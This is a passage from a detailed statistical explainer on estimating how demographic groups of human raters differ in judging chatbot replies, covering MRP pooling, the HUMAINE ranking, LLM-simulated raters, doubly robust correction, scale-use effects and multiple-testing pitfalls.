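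The simulation was also as favourable to weighting as possible, because the type of rater was the only systematic source of disagreement, the researchers knew everyone's type, and joiners and non-joiners in the same cell rated alike by design. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreements are more complicated, that raters sometimes give false information about themselves, and that it is hard to know which traits matter for a task. A stronger test would be to train a model on ratings from real volunteers, adjusted by age or ethnicity, and compare its predictions with the ratings of a probability sample.

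## Estimating small groups with pooled models and simulated raters

When the company weighted its ratings by group and age, 20 older P raters had half the weight in P's figure. If it also splits people by sex and education, some cells will have two or three raters and others none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, uses ratings from the rest of the panel to help estimate these cells. This steadies the estimates for small groups but also pulls them towards everybody else's, which is awkward when the panel is meant to find out whether groups differ. Some researchers go further and fill the gaps with ratings from a language model that plays a member of the missing group, but models did this badly in tests published in 2026.

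### Borrowing from other cells

In MRP, the researcher first fits a model that predicts ratings from traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, and uses it to estimate the average rating in every cell, including the empty ones. The researcher then applies ordinary post-stratification, multiplying each cell's estimate by the cell's population share and adding up the results. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) calls MRP the dominant method for estimating public opinion in areas where a national poll has few respondents, such as US states and British constituencies.

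"Multilevel" refers to the way the model treats cells. A researcher could estimate each cell from its own raters alone, or give every cell the panel's overall average. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) describes these as the ends of a continuum, and a multilevel model uses the data to decide how far along it to go. In the simplest version, from Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, the estimate for cell c is approximately

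$$\hat\theta_c = \frac{\bar y_c + \delta_c\,\bar y}{1+\delta_c}, \qquad \delta_c = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_c\,\sigma_b^2}$$

Here $\bar y_c$ is the average rating from the cell's $n_c$ raters, and $\bar y$ is the average for the whole panel. The variance of single ratings within a cell is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the true cell averages is $\sigma_b^2$.

Suppose a cell has ten raters, six of whom object to the chatbot's replies, while 40% of the whole panel objects. A yes-or-no rating with a 60% chance of a yes has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the between-cell variance is 0.01, so that cells typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points, then δ is 0.24 / (10 × 0.01), or 2.4. The cell's estimate is (0.60 + 2.4 × 0.40) / 3.4, or about 46%.

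The model discounts the cell's 60% because ten people are weak evidence. Their margin of error is about 30 points, and cells in this example seldom differ from the average by more than 20, so much of the observed gap is probably luck. The pooled estimate has a margin of about 16 points. With more raters, the cell's own data count for more:

| Raters in the cell | Objections observed | Pooled estimate |
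|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 40% |
| 10 | 60% | 46% |
| 100 | 60% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

The first row shows why the method suits panels with many traits. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) points out that simple post-stratification fails when cells are empty. A pooled model gives an estimate for every cell, although for an empty cell it is only an educated guess.

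### What pooling does to a difference

If 60% of raters object in one cell of ten and 30% object in another, the pooled estimates are 46% and 37%, using the same variances as before. Pooling reduces the difference from 30 points to 9.

Pooling can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose a panel has 10 raters from one minority and 100 from another, and 60% of the raters in each group object. The table gives estimates of 46% for the first group and 56% for the second, a 10-point gap even though the two groups objected at the same rate. Equal group sizes largely prevent this, because the model then adjusts both estimates to the same degree.

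There is a good case for accepting some of this. On a panel with 60 cells, the most extreme results will mostly be due to chance, and a researcher who reports them as findings will often be wrong. Even if the true rate in the ten-person cell is 60%, the pooled estimate is typically off by about 15 points, which is no worse than the raw figure. But nearly all the pooled estimates would be too low. If the company repeated the study many times with ten new raters each time, the raw figures would average 60% and the pooled ones about 46%.

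Si warns that a simple model can shrink small cells too much, and recommends giving the model more information about them. The model then pulls each cell towards a prediction for that kind of person instead of the overall average. Suppose the ten raters are older members of P, and data from the rest of the panel suggest that older people object 10 points more than average and members of P another 5 points more. The prediction for the cell is 55%, and with the same variances the pooled estimate is 56%. The model still shrinks any difference specific to older members of P, beyond the effects of being older and of belonging to P.

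Pooling works best with many cells, because the model has to estimate how much the cells differ. With only two groups, the model has almost no basis for that estimate, so the result depends heavily on the prior, which is the researcher's assumption about the likely size of the differences before seeing the data. A company with 500 raters from each of P and Q has little reason to pool the two groups. It can subtract one average from the other and pool only the finer cells within each group. If it does pool the two groups, it should also publish the unpooled difference.

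Like weighting, MRP assumes that volunteers rate as other people in their cell would. When a cell has few raters, MRP can also use ratings from volunteers in other cells, but it has no ratings from people who never joined.

### When the joint table is missing

To average the model's estimates by population share, the researcher needs a joint table showing how many people have each combination of the traits in the model. Official sources often don't provide one. Some researchers assume that the traits are independent, and others use a survey to estimate how the traits are related. Marbach instead calculates the highest and lowest estimates that the published totals allow.

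The earlier example with P and Q shows when this matters. Young members of P object 30% of the time and older members 50%, and in Q the rates are 25% and 45%. The company knows only that P is 20% of adults and that 70% of adults are under 40. The population average is 32% whatever the joint table, because age adds the same 20 points in both groups. But P's own average could be anywhere from 30%, if all its members are young, to 50%, if all are older.

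If 30% of Q objected regardless of age, the population average would also become uncertain. It would be 30% if all of P were young and 34% if all of P were older. Separate totals are therefore enough for a population average when the effects of the traits simply add up, but even then they are not enough for a group's own average. Marbach adds that the models researchers use are seldom additive on the percentage scale.

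### HUMAINE

The HUMAINE project of Petrova and colleagues uses a pooled model to rank 28 chatbots. Its 23,404 participants came from 22 groups, each defined by a country and one trait. Six groups are based on age (three in each country), eight on ethnicity and eight on political affiliation. The same American could therefore belong to three groups, as a Hispanic person, an 18-to-34-year-old and a Democrat.

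Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages to both chatbots. They then compared the two overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety.

The statistical model gives each chatbot a skill θ and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the sums of the three adjustments for chatbots A and B, A's advantage is

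$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

and the chances of a win for A and of a tie are

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. For example, if A's skill is 0.2 higher than B's and ν is 0.22, A wins 54% of comparisons, loses 36% and ties 10%. If older raters' adjustments favour B by 0.3, η falls to about 0.03 for them, and A wins 46% and loses 44%.

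Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far each chatbot's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety.

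These results are useful and come from an unusually large panel, but ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in their scores could move them several places. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of two chatbots, so an average chatbot appeared about 130 to 190 times per group. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points on a chatbot's share of wins.

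The prior has the opposite effect, since it favours small differences between groups. The typical size of the adjustments for a trait has an exponential prior with a mean of 1/12, or about 0.08. Adjustments of that size would change a group's results between two evenly matched chatbots by only two or three percentage points. This is a sensible protection against noise, and the data can outweigh the prior if a difference is large. But the model estimates the typical size separately for each trait, so it shrinks the adjustments most for traits that seem to matter least. The contrast between age and ethnicity may therefore be somewhat smaller than the rank shifts suggest.

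### What HUMAINE's population adjustment assumes

The team calculates the overall ranking by averaging each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by separate population shares for age, ethnicity and politics. This doesn't require a joint table of population shares for every combination of those traits, because the adjustments are additive. For example, a rater being over 55 changes a chatbot's estimated skill by the same amount whether the rater is Black or White.

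Petrova and colleagues tested that assumption on tie rates. They calculated how much of the variation between combined groups, such as older Democrats, remained after adding up the separate effects of the two traits. In the United States, 7% remained for age and politics, and about 41% for ethnicity paired with either. In Britain, 50% remained for politics and ethnicity, but some of the groups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK supplied 26 comparisons, so few that chance alone could easily move a 10% tie rate by 6 points. Tie rates measure how often people can't choose between chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence of which ones people prefer.

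The researchers kept the additive model because it is easier to interpret and because nearly half of the cells that combine all three traits had fewer than 100 comparisons. That choice is reasonable for an overall ranking, but it makes the model poorly suited to studying a group such as older Black Americans, since it can't represent a preference specific to them.

The team also averages skills first and then converts the result into wins, which can give a different result from averaging the wins. In an extreme case, 80% of people mildly prefer A (η = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer B (η = −2). The average advantage is zero, so the two chatbots get equal scores. But A would get 57% of the points from the whole population, with a tie counted as half a win. The differences between groups in HUMAINE are probably too small for this to matter much.

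The political shares are a more practical problem. The paper describes all its population weights as census data, but neither the American nor the British census asks about politics, so these shares must come from polls or election results.

HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender or education; Petrova and colleagues leave that to future work. If the older participants were less educated than the younger ones, for example, the estimated effect of age would include some of the effect of education.

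Participants also chose their own topics, which causes the same problem as in PRISM. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a chatbot good at technology questions would rank higher among the young even if both age groups had the same standards. The rank shifts are useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but they don't isolate the between-group difference D.

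Letting participants choose their topics probably also explains the 65% tie rate. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended chats don't consistently raise questions of trust or safety. They recommend more specialised scenarios for judging these qualities. HUMAINE is therefore weak evidence on whether groups disagree about safety, which many rating panels are meant to measure.

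### Asking a model to play the missing raters

A language model can produce thousands of ratings for very little money, which makes it appealing where human raters are scarce. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, such as a Black woman aged 45 to 49 with a degree, and asks the model to rate a reply as she would. These simulated raters are useful for comparing demographic groups only if their ratings differ between groups in the way real people's ratings do.

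Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. For each text and demographic group, they compared the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of the group's ratings, using the same kind of closeness score as the studies of models' opinions described earlier. With no demographic description in the prompt, every chat-trained model was closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones.

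Adding a demographic description to the prompt often made the models' ratings less accurate. When the researchers told chat-trained models to answer as a Black person, the models' ratings moved further from those of Black raters, especially on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its scores by 0.039. A company that used these simulated ratings in place of missing raters would have overstated how much Black raters differ from the average and reported a difference for women that the human ratings barely show.

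Base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, moved closer to nearly every group when given a description. Larger models did no better, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Each text had only about six human ratings, so the match for any single text means little, but the averages over thousands of texts are more reliable.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also compared base and chat-trained models, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The models simulated individual respondents from six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their true size, and chat-trained models roughly doubled them.

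Chat-trained models generally did better when the researchers asked them directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but on average about 14% of its predicted answers went to the wrong option, compared with 27% for a guess that split answers equally among the options. An error of that size could hide or create the 10-point difference between P and Q.

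Those six groups included Democrats and Republicans, whose large disagreements about the economy are widely discussed. Models have more difficulty with less familiar differences. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) used international survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others, and divided respondents into more than 600 cells by country, age, education and other traits. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several open models, some of them further trained on German or Mexican survey answers.

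The models' answers were fairly close to those of each cell, with a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1. But predicting the survey's average answers for every cell was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the pairs of cells that differed most in the survey also differed most in the models' answers. The median correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Noise in small survey cells would keep even a perfect model's score below 1, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation so close to zero.

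Most of the models in that study understated the differences between cells, whereas the chat-trained models in the Pew comparison exaggerated the differences between groups. A researcher therefore can't correct simulated ratings by scaling all the differences by a standard amount. The only safe approach is to check the simulated ratings against real ratings from the same groups.

### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

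Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to use simulated ratings without trusting them. They train a second model to predict human ratings from the rater's traits, the content and the simulated rating. They then average its predictions over the target population and add a correction from the human raters:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\alpha_j\,\big(y_j-\hat\mu_j\big)$$

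The first sum covers N person-reply pairs from the target population, with $\hat\mu_i$ as the predicted rating for each pair. The second covers the n human ratings. It multiplies the difference between each actual rating $y_j$ and its prediction by a weight $\hat\alpha_j$ that makes the raters and the replies they judged resemble the target population.

Half of P's members are under 40. Of the younger half, 30% actually object, and of the older half, 50% do, which averages 40%. The panel, however, has 80 younger P raters and only 20 older ones. Suppose the second model predicts 25% for younger members and 35% for older ones, so its average for P is 30%. The human raters object more often than predicted, by 5 points among the younger and 15 among the older. Correct weights count the two halves equally, so the correction is 10 points and the estimate is 40%.

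If the predictions had been right, the correction would have been zero and the estimate would have been 40%, even with bad weights. The method is called "doubly robust" because only the predictions or the weights need to be right. If both are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be right, and the correction can make it better or worse. With the poor predictions and no weighting, the correction is 7 points and the estimate is 37%, which is closer to the true 40% than the 34% from the raters alone or the 30% from the predictions alone. But if the second model had wrongly predicted 35% for younger members and 45% for older ones, the predictions would still have averaged the correct 40%, and an unweighted correction of −3 points would have moved the estimate to 37%. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026), nobody has shown that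 MRP is doubly robust.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on biased samples they created from two of the datasets described earlier. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time for the 2023 conversation ratings by Aroyo and colleagues, and 93% of the time for PRISM. With the best earlier method of combining human and simulated ratings, the rates were 40% and 66%. Intervals from simulated ratings alone never contained the true average in either dataset.

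The PRISM test is less realistic than it sounds, because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings. In the main tests on both datasets, the researchers also made the simulated ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings they were trying to predict. On the conversation data, they also tried actual ratings from GPT-5. These had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, and the doubly robust method still outperformed the earlier one.

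Neither test could include the difference between people who join online panels and people who don't. Like weighting, the method assumes that volunteers rate as other people with the same recorded traits would. In the earlier case, 50% of older P members object, but only 40% of those who join panels do. The second model learns the 40% from the volunteers, and their ratings then match it. The method therefore estimates 35% for P, the same wrong answer that weighting gave. The double protection doesn't help because both parts of the method learn from the same volunteers.

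The tests also measured overall averages. To compare P with Q, a company would need a separate estimate for each group, and enough human raters in each to correct the model's mistakes about that group. Good simulated ratings could narrow the margin of error, but the company couldn't correct them for a group with no human raters.

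## Telling a difference in judgement from a difference in how people use the scale

Suppose the company's P and Q raters answer exactly as all of P and all of Q would, and P's average harm score is 0.5 points higher than Q's on a scale from 1 to 5. This gap doesn't prove that P finds the chatbot's replies more harmful. P's members may understand "harmful" more broadly, give high scores more readily, or have seen worse replies. Quotas and weights can't separate these explanations, because a survey of every adult in the country could produce the same gap for the same reasons.

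### Four causes of a gap

Most researchers who compare groups want to know whether the groups experience the same output differently. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, for example, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that people rating social media comments were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group.

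Groups may also read the question differently. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code banned, presumably because breaking a rule has consequences. If P's members take "harmful" to mean "unpleasant" and Q's take it to mean "bad enough to block", P will give higher harm scores to replies that both groups dislike equally.

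People also have different habits when using a scale. Some prefer the ends, others prefer the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example from ratings of how offensive a Reddit comment was. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, four men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but if a score of 4 or more counts as an objection, one of the women objected and none of the men did. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general, but the example shows how much can depend on the choice of summary. When raters compare two chatbots, as in HUMAINE, the equivalent habit is declaring a tie.

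Finally, the groups may have judged different material, as could have happened in HUMAINE, where participants chose their own topics. This can also happen by accident. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed several sets of harmful-language ratings. In one, Hindu raters seemed to react unusually to comments containing slang, misspellings or foreign scripts. In fact, more Hindu raters had happened to receive such comments, and they tended to rate those particular comments as not hateful.

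### Random assignment and question wording

Differences in material are the easiest to remove. The company pools all the replies and draws each rater's set at random, so that P and Q raters see equally bad replies on average. Otherwise, the groups' averages can differ even if everyone agrees about every reply. For example, if bad replies score one point higher than good ones, and make up 60% of what P's raters see and 40% of what Q's raters see, P's average will be 0.2 points higher. It is better still to compare the groups' ratings of each reply and then average the differences. Drawing the sets at random also keeps the comparison separate from any unequal treatment of users by the chatbot, which needs its own test.

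The company can also test the wording by randomly assigning half the raters in each group to answer "Would this reply upset you?" and the other half to answer "Should the company block this reply?" If P and Q differ on "harmful" but not on either narrower question, they probably understand "harmful" differently.

The timing of questions about raters' identity may also matter. In one arm of the hate speech study *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters disclosed their identity only after labelling the posts, so that thinking about it wouldn't affect their answers. A company that already has its raters' details from a recruitment platform can easily do the same.

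### Control items: from 0.5 points to 0.1

To measure habits with the scale, the company can add control items, which are replies that P and Q have no reason to judge differently. Suppose these are answers about car repair, ranging from slightly careless to dangerous. The average harm scores are:

| | P | Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies being tested | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Control replies | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
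| Gap after correction | | | 0.1 |

Writing T for the average on the tested replies and C for the average on the controls, the correction is

$$D_{\text{corr}} = (T_P - T_Q) - (C_P - C_Q) = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$$

P's raters also score bad car advice 0.4 points higher, so most of the original gap looks like a habit of giving higher scores.

The correction does not necessarily make the result less precise, because it also removes much of the variation between individual raters. Suppose each group has 200 raters, and the standard deviation of their personal averages is 0.8 points on both kinds of reply. The margin of error on the raw gap is then 0.16. If the correlation between raters' two averages is 0.6, the correction narrows the margin to 0.14, so the corrected gap of 0.1 is compatible with no difference. If the correlation were below 0.5, the correction would widen the margin.

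The correction depends on the choice of controls. If P's members do worry more about bad car advice, and half of the 0.4-point control gap reflects that worry, the right answer is 0.3 and the company has subtracted a real difference. Controls about a neutral subject make this less likely, but people may use the scale differently for car advice than for jokes about their religion. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off, so the company should report the gap both with and without the correction.

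The controls also have to cover the same part of the scale as the tested replies. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking data quality with clear-cut control samples, on which no reasonable person would disagree. These help catch careless raters but are poor for measuring scale habits, because a reply that everyone scores 1 can't show a gap between groups. If P's raters prefer the ends of the scale, they will score mild controls lower than Q's raters do and severe controls higher, and averaging all the controls may hide the habit completely. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) has a good design for this. Every rater's batch included six reference comments chosen from six levels of hatefulness, so nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

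### Short described cases

Survey researchers have a related method called anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates a few short descriptions before judging the real material. The company might describe three chatbots that respond to a question about headaches. One gives a rude but correct answer, another recommends a useless remedy, and another recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers. It then records where each rater puts a real reply relative to these cases:

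| | Rude answer | Useless remedy | Dangerous dose | Real reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater from P | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater from Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two raters' scores for the real reply differ by a point, but both raters consider it as bad as the useless remedy. Unlike subtracting group averages, comparing each rater's score for the real reply with their score for the useless remedy corrects for each person's use of the scale separately and doesn't require scores to be equally spaced.

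The method requires that both groups agree on how bad each described case is, and that raters judge descriptions by the same standard as real replies. If a rater scores the rude answer above the dangerous dose, the method can't place that rater's other scores.

### Checking that a question works alike in both groups

If raters answer several questions about each output, researchers can check whether one of the questions behaves unusually in one group. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain a statistical model for such data, the many-facet Rasch model. They apply it to a collection of hate speech ratings in which 11,143 people answered ten questions per comment. Suppose rater j is choosing between answer k and the next lower answer to question i about comment n. The model gives the probability of the higher answer as

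$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_n - b_i - s_j - u_k)}}$$

Here h is the comment's hatefulness, b is how hard it is to get a high answer on the question, s is how reluctant this rater is to give high answers, and u is the difficulty of that step on the scale. If h is 1 and both b and u are 0, a rater with an s of 0.5 will choose the higher answer 62% of the time, while a more reluctant rater with an s of 1.5 will choose it 38% of the time.

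To compare groups, researchers estimate the difficulty of each question separately in P and in Q, put the estimates on a common scale and test whether they still differ. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes this procedure for a physics test. Suppose the difficulties of questions about insult, disrespect and humiliation are −0.5, 0 and 1.0 in P, and −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in Q. Subtracting 0.3 from all of Q's figures makes the first two questions match, but leaves humiliation at 0.3 in Q and 1.0 in P. Relative to how they answer the other questions, P's raters are therefore less ready than Q's to call a comment humiliating. The two groups may well understand the word differently.

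This check can't show what caused the 0.3 difference that the researchers subtracted to line up the scales. P's members might give higher scores out of habit, or they might find every comment more hateful, and either would produce the same ratings. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that older and younger raters had different patterns of answers to questions about hate speech, but similarly warned that these patterns don't directly show how their beliefs differ.

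Differences between groups are easier to interpret as differences in judgement when they depend on the content. According to *Annotators with Attitudes*, more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A general habit of giving low scores would have lowered their toxicity ratings for both. Because the two differences are in opposite directions, an average over both kinds of post could show no difference between conservatives and liberals.

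In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object that models like the Rasch model force everyone onto one scale and treat differences of opinion as error. They instead measure whether a group gives higher scores to more serious violations, and whether its scores distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

Mishra and colleagues used the image ratings of Rastogi and colleagues, first taking trained raters' verdicts as the reference. Higher scores from Latino and East Asian raters were the least reliable sign of a more serious violation, although these raters separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as others. When the reference was the rest of the ordinary raters, the Black groups matched it least. They suggest that the crowd's judgement may miss harms that Black raters see. A group can therefore appear to use the scale badly only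 because the reference leaves out its point of view.

### Men, women and toxic replies

A published difference between groups can be hard to interpret. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* reports that men rated a model's responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented the study in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, including 510 men and 549 women. The sample was young, with 44% aged 18 to 30 and only 4% over 60. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, and rated how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful.

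The 18% is a difference in odds, not in scores. The researchers merged the five answers into agree, neutral and disagree, and the extended version of the paper (2025) reports an odds ratio of 0.821 for men. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would, and if 30% of women agreed, about 26% of comparable men would. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 28% lower odds.

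Men and women probably didn't differ because they rated different material, since it was assigned at random. Men also probably weren't reluctant to agree in general, because their ratings were lower than women's only for toxicity and stereotypical bias, and were close to women's for helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants for sensitivity and emotional awareness but not for toxicity or bias, so a general habit of giving higher ratings doesn't seem to explain that difference either. But without control items, the study can't show whether men found the replies less toxic or had a higher threshold for calling a reply toxic.

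The difference between women's and men's ratings carried over into the models trained on them. Ali and colleagues trained seven models once on women's ratings and once on men's, then had GPT-4o mini score the models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on average.

### How much demographic traits explain

In other recent work, demographic traits appear almost irrelevant. Maurer and colleagues analysed two datasets in full, one on offensive comments and one on hate speech, and found no rater trait that had a reliable effect by itself in either. An earlier paper on the offensive comments had reported significant demographic differences, but these all disappeared when Maurer and colleagues allowed each rater a personal baseline.

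Repeated ratings probably explain much of this. After cleaning, the offensive-comment data had about 13,000 ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each. If the correlation between two ratings by the same person is 0.2, as in the earlier examples, the margin of error on a group difference is about 3.3 times what it would be for 13,000 independent ratings.

But 262 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. With the same correlation and two equal groups, the margin is about 0.11 standard deviations of a single rating. The difference between men and women in the toxicity study converts to about the same size, so a panel of 262 could easily miss it. Ali and colleagues had four times as many raters and gave each a personal baseline, so the disappearance of the earlier effects doesn't undermine their result.

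Some studies try to predict individual ratings instead. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares predictions based on a rater's demographics with predictions based on examples of the rater's other answers. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which demographics predicted people's judgements less well than their past ratings or values did.

The share of variance that a trait explains is the fraction of all the variation in ratings that would disappear if everyone gave their group's average. For two groups of equal size that differ by d standard deviations, it is

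$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

For the difference between men and women in toxicity ratings, this gives about 0.3%.

A difference between groups can matter even when it explains such a small share of the variance. In the company's example, 40% of P and 30% of Q object to the replies. If the groups are equal in size, group membership explains only 1.1% of the variance in verdicts. Knowing someone's group wouldn't even help to guess their verdict, since most people in both groups find the replies acceptable. But if a million people from each group see the replies, 100,000 more will object in P than in Q. Individual differences largely cancel out in the average of a big group, while the difference between the groups remains.

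The small share does mean that members of the same group disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore helps little in predicting what she will think of a particular reply.

Readers also need to know which variance a percentage refers to. If stable differences between raters make up a fifth of all the variation in ratings, a trait that explains 1.1% of the total explains 5.5% of the differences between raters. Effect sizes also depend on which items are rated. *Activating the Annotator* deliberately uses ambiguous posts, where a rater's background is most likely to matter, and warns that its effects should be read as an upper bound for ordinary material.

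### Combined groups

Some differences appear only when researchers analyze traits together. In the hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found no reliable effect of age or ideology alone. But older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals. Averaging over all raters would largely hide both differences.

Suppose these percentages of raters object to a chatbot's replies:

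| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 35% |
| Black | 40% | 60% |

Among White raters, being older adds 5 points to the share who object, and among younger raters, being Black adds 10. If these effects added up, 45% of older Black raters would object. The actual figure is 60%, and neither age nor ethnicity alone explains the extra 15 points.

Establishing this takes many raters. With 250 raters in each cell, the margin of error on the 15 points is about 12, twice the margin on a simple comparison between two groups of 500. Halving that margin would take 4,000 raters in total. Dividing the cells by sex as well would leave 125 older Black women, and if 60% of them objected, the margin on that figure would be almost 9 points. Real panels often have far fewer people in such groups. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists raters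 by sex, age, ethnicity, education and region, and several of its combinations have four or fewer English-language raters.

A company that cares about older Black women should therefore recruit enough of them that it can report their ratings directly. If it has only a few, it can describe what they objected to, but it shouldn't present their average rating as the view of older Black women in general.

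### False positives

Thirty combined groups make 435 pairs. If none of the groups really differed, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 22 significant differences. Testing one pair of groups on each of 1,000 images would produce about 50.

In the toxicity study, for example, the regressions compare 14 demographic categories with a reference group on each of five questions, which makes 70 tests. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results, and the researchers report seven.

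The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy for running many tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.07%. Three of the seven results meet that threshold, but men's lower toxicity ratings, with a p-value of 0.2%, do not.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, rather than to prevent any at all. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 5% / 70. The toxicity result ranks fifth, so its limit is 0.36%. It passes, but the two results for conservatives fail.

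Even passing the strict test doesn't make a result convincing. In one of the three results that pass, people aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of finding the replies helpful than people aged 18 to 30. The odds were only 6% lower for people in their forties and 9% lower for those over 60. It is hard to see why opinions would change so sharply at 51 and change back after 60, and the 51-to-60 group had only 94 people.

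Checking a result on new raters is better than any correction. Maurer and colleagues did this with toxicity ratings from 4,309 people in several countries. They randomly split the raters in half, into two groups with similar demographics that had judged the same comments, and analysed each group separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups. Some of the others may be real effects that one group was too small to detect, but a company that had seen only one group's ratings could not have told which ones they were.

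## Testing how far hidden selection could change the finding

A difference that turns up again among new raters is probably not due to chance. It could still be due to who volunteers, because the new raters are volunteers too. The company can't measure this bias directly, since it has no ratings from people who don't join online panels. But it can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change its finding, and then look for signs of selection that strong.

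### The bias that would erase the difference

Suppose the company has 500 raters from each group, with the right mix of ages in each, and finds that 40% of P and 30% of Q object to the replies. If hidden selection makes P's figure too high by $b_P$ and Q's by $b_Q$, the measured difference, apart from random error, is

$$\hat D = D + (b_P - b_Q)$$

Equal biases cancel and unequal ones don't:

| Bias in P | Bias in Q | True difference if the panel shows 10 points |
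|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 10 |
| +5 | 0 | 5 |
| +10 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 15 |

An unequal bias of 10 points would erase the finding. The margin of error on the difference is 5.9 points, so an unequal bias of 4.1 points could make the finding inconclusive by bringing the lower end of the interval down to zero.

Biases of this size are plausible. In Pew's 2021 comparison, the opt-in samples had average errors of 7.2 points for Black adults and 5.8 for White adults. But these are averages of absolute errors, so they don't show whether the figures were too high or too low. The difference between the groups would be off by 1.4 points if both figures were too high by those amounts, but by 13 if one was too high and the other too low. The errors also concern facts such as benefits and allergies, not opinions of a chatbot.

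A bias is easier to judge when expressed as how much more likely objectors are to join the panel than other people. If only 30% of P really objects, a random sample would have 30 objectors for every 70 other people, but the company's panel has 40 for every 60. Objectors in P would have to be 56% more likely to join than other members of P (40/60 divided by 30/70), while in Q joining would have to be unrelated to objecting. If objectors were 56% more likely to join in both groups, the true figures would be 30% and about 22%, and most of the difference would remain. The company should therefore worry most about anything that attracts or repels objectors in one group but not the other.

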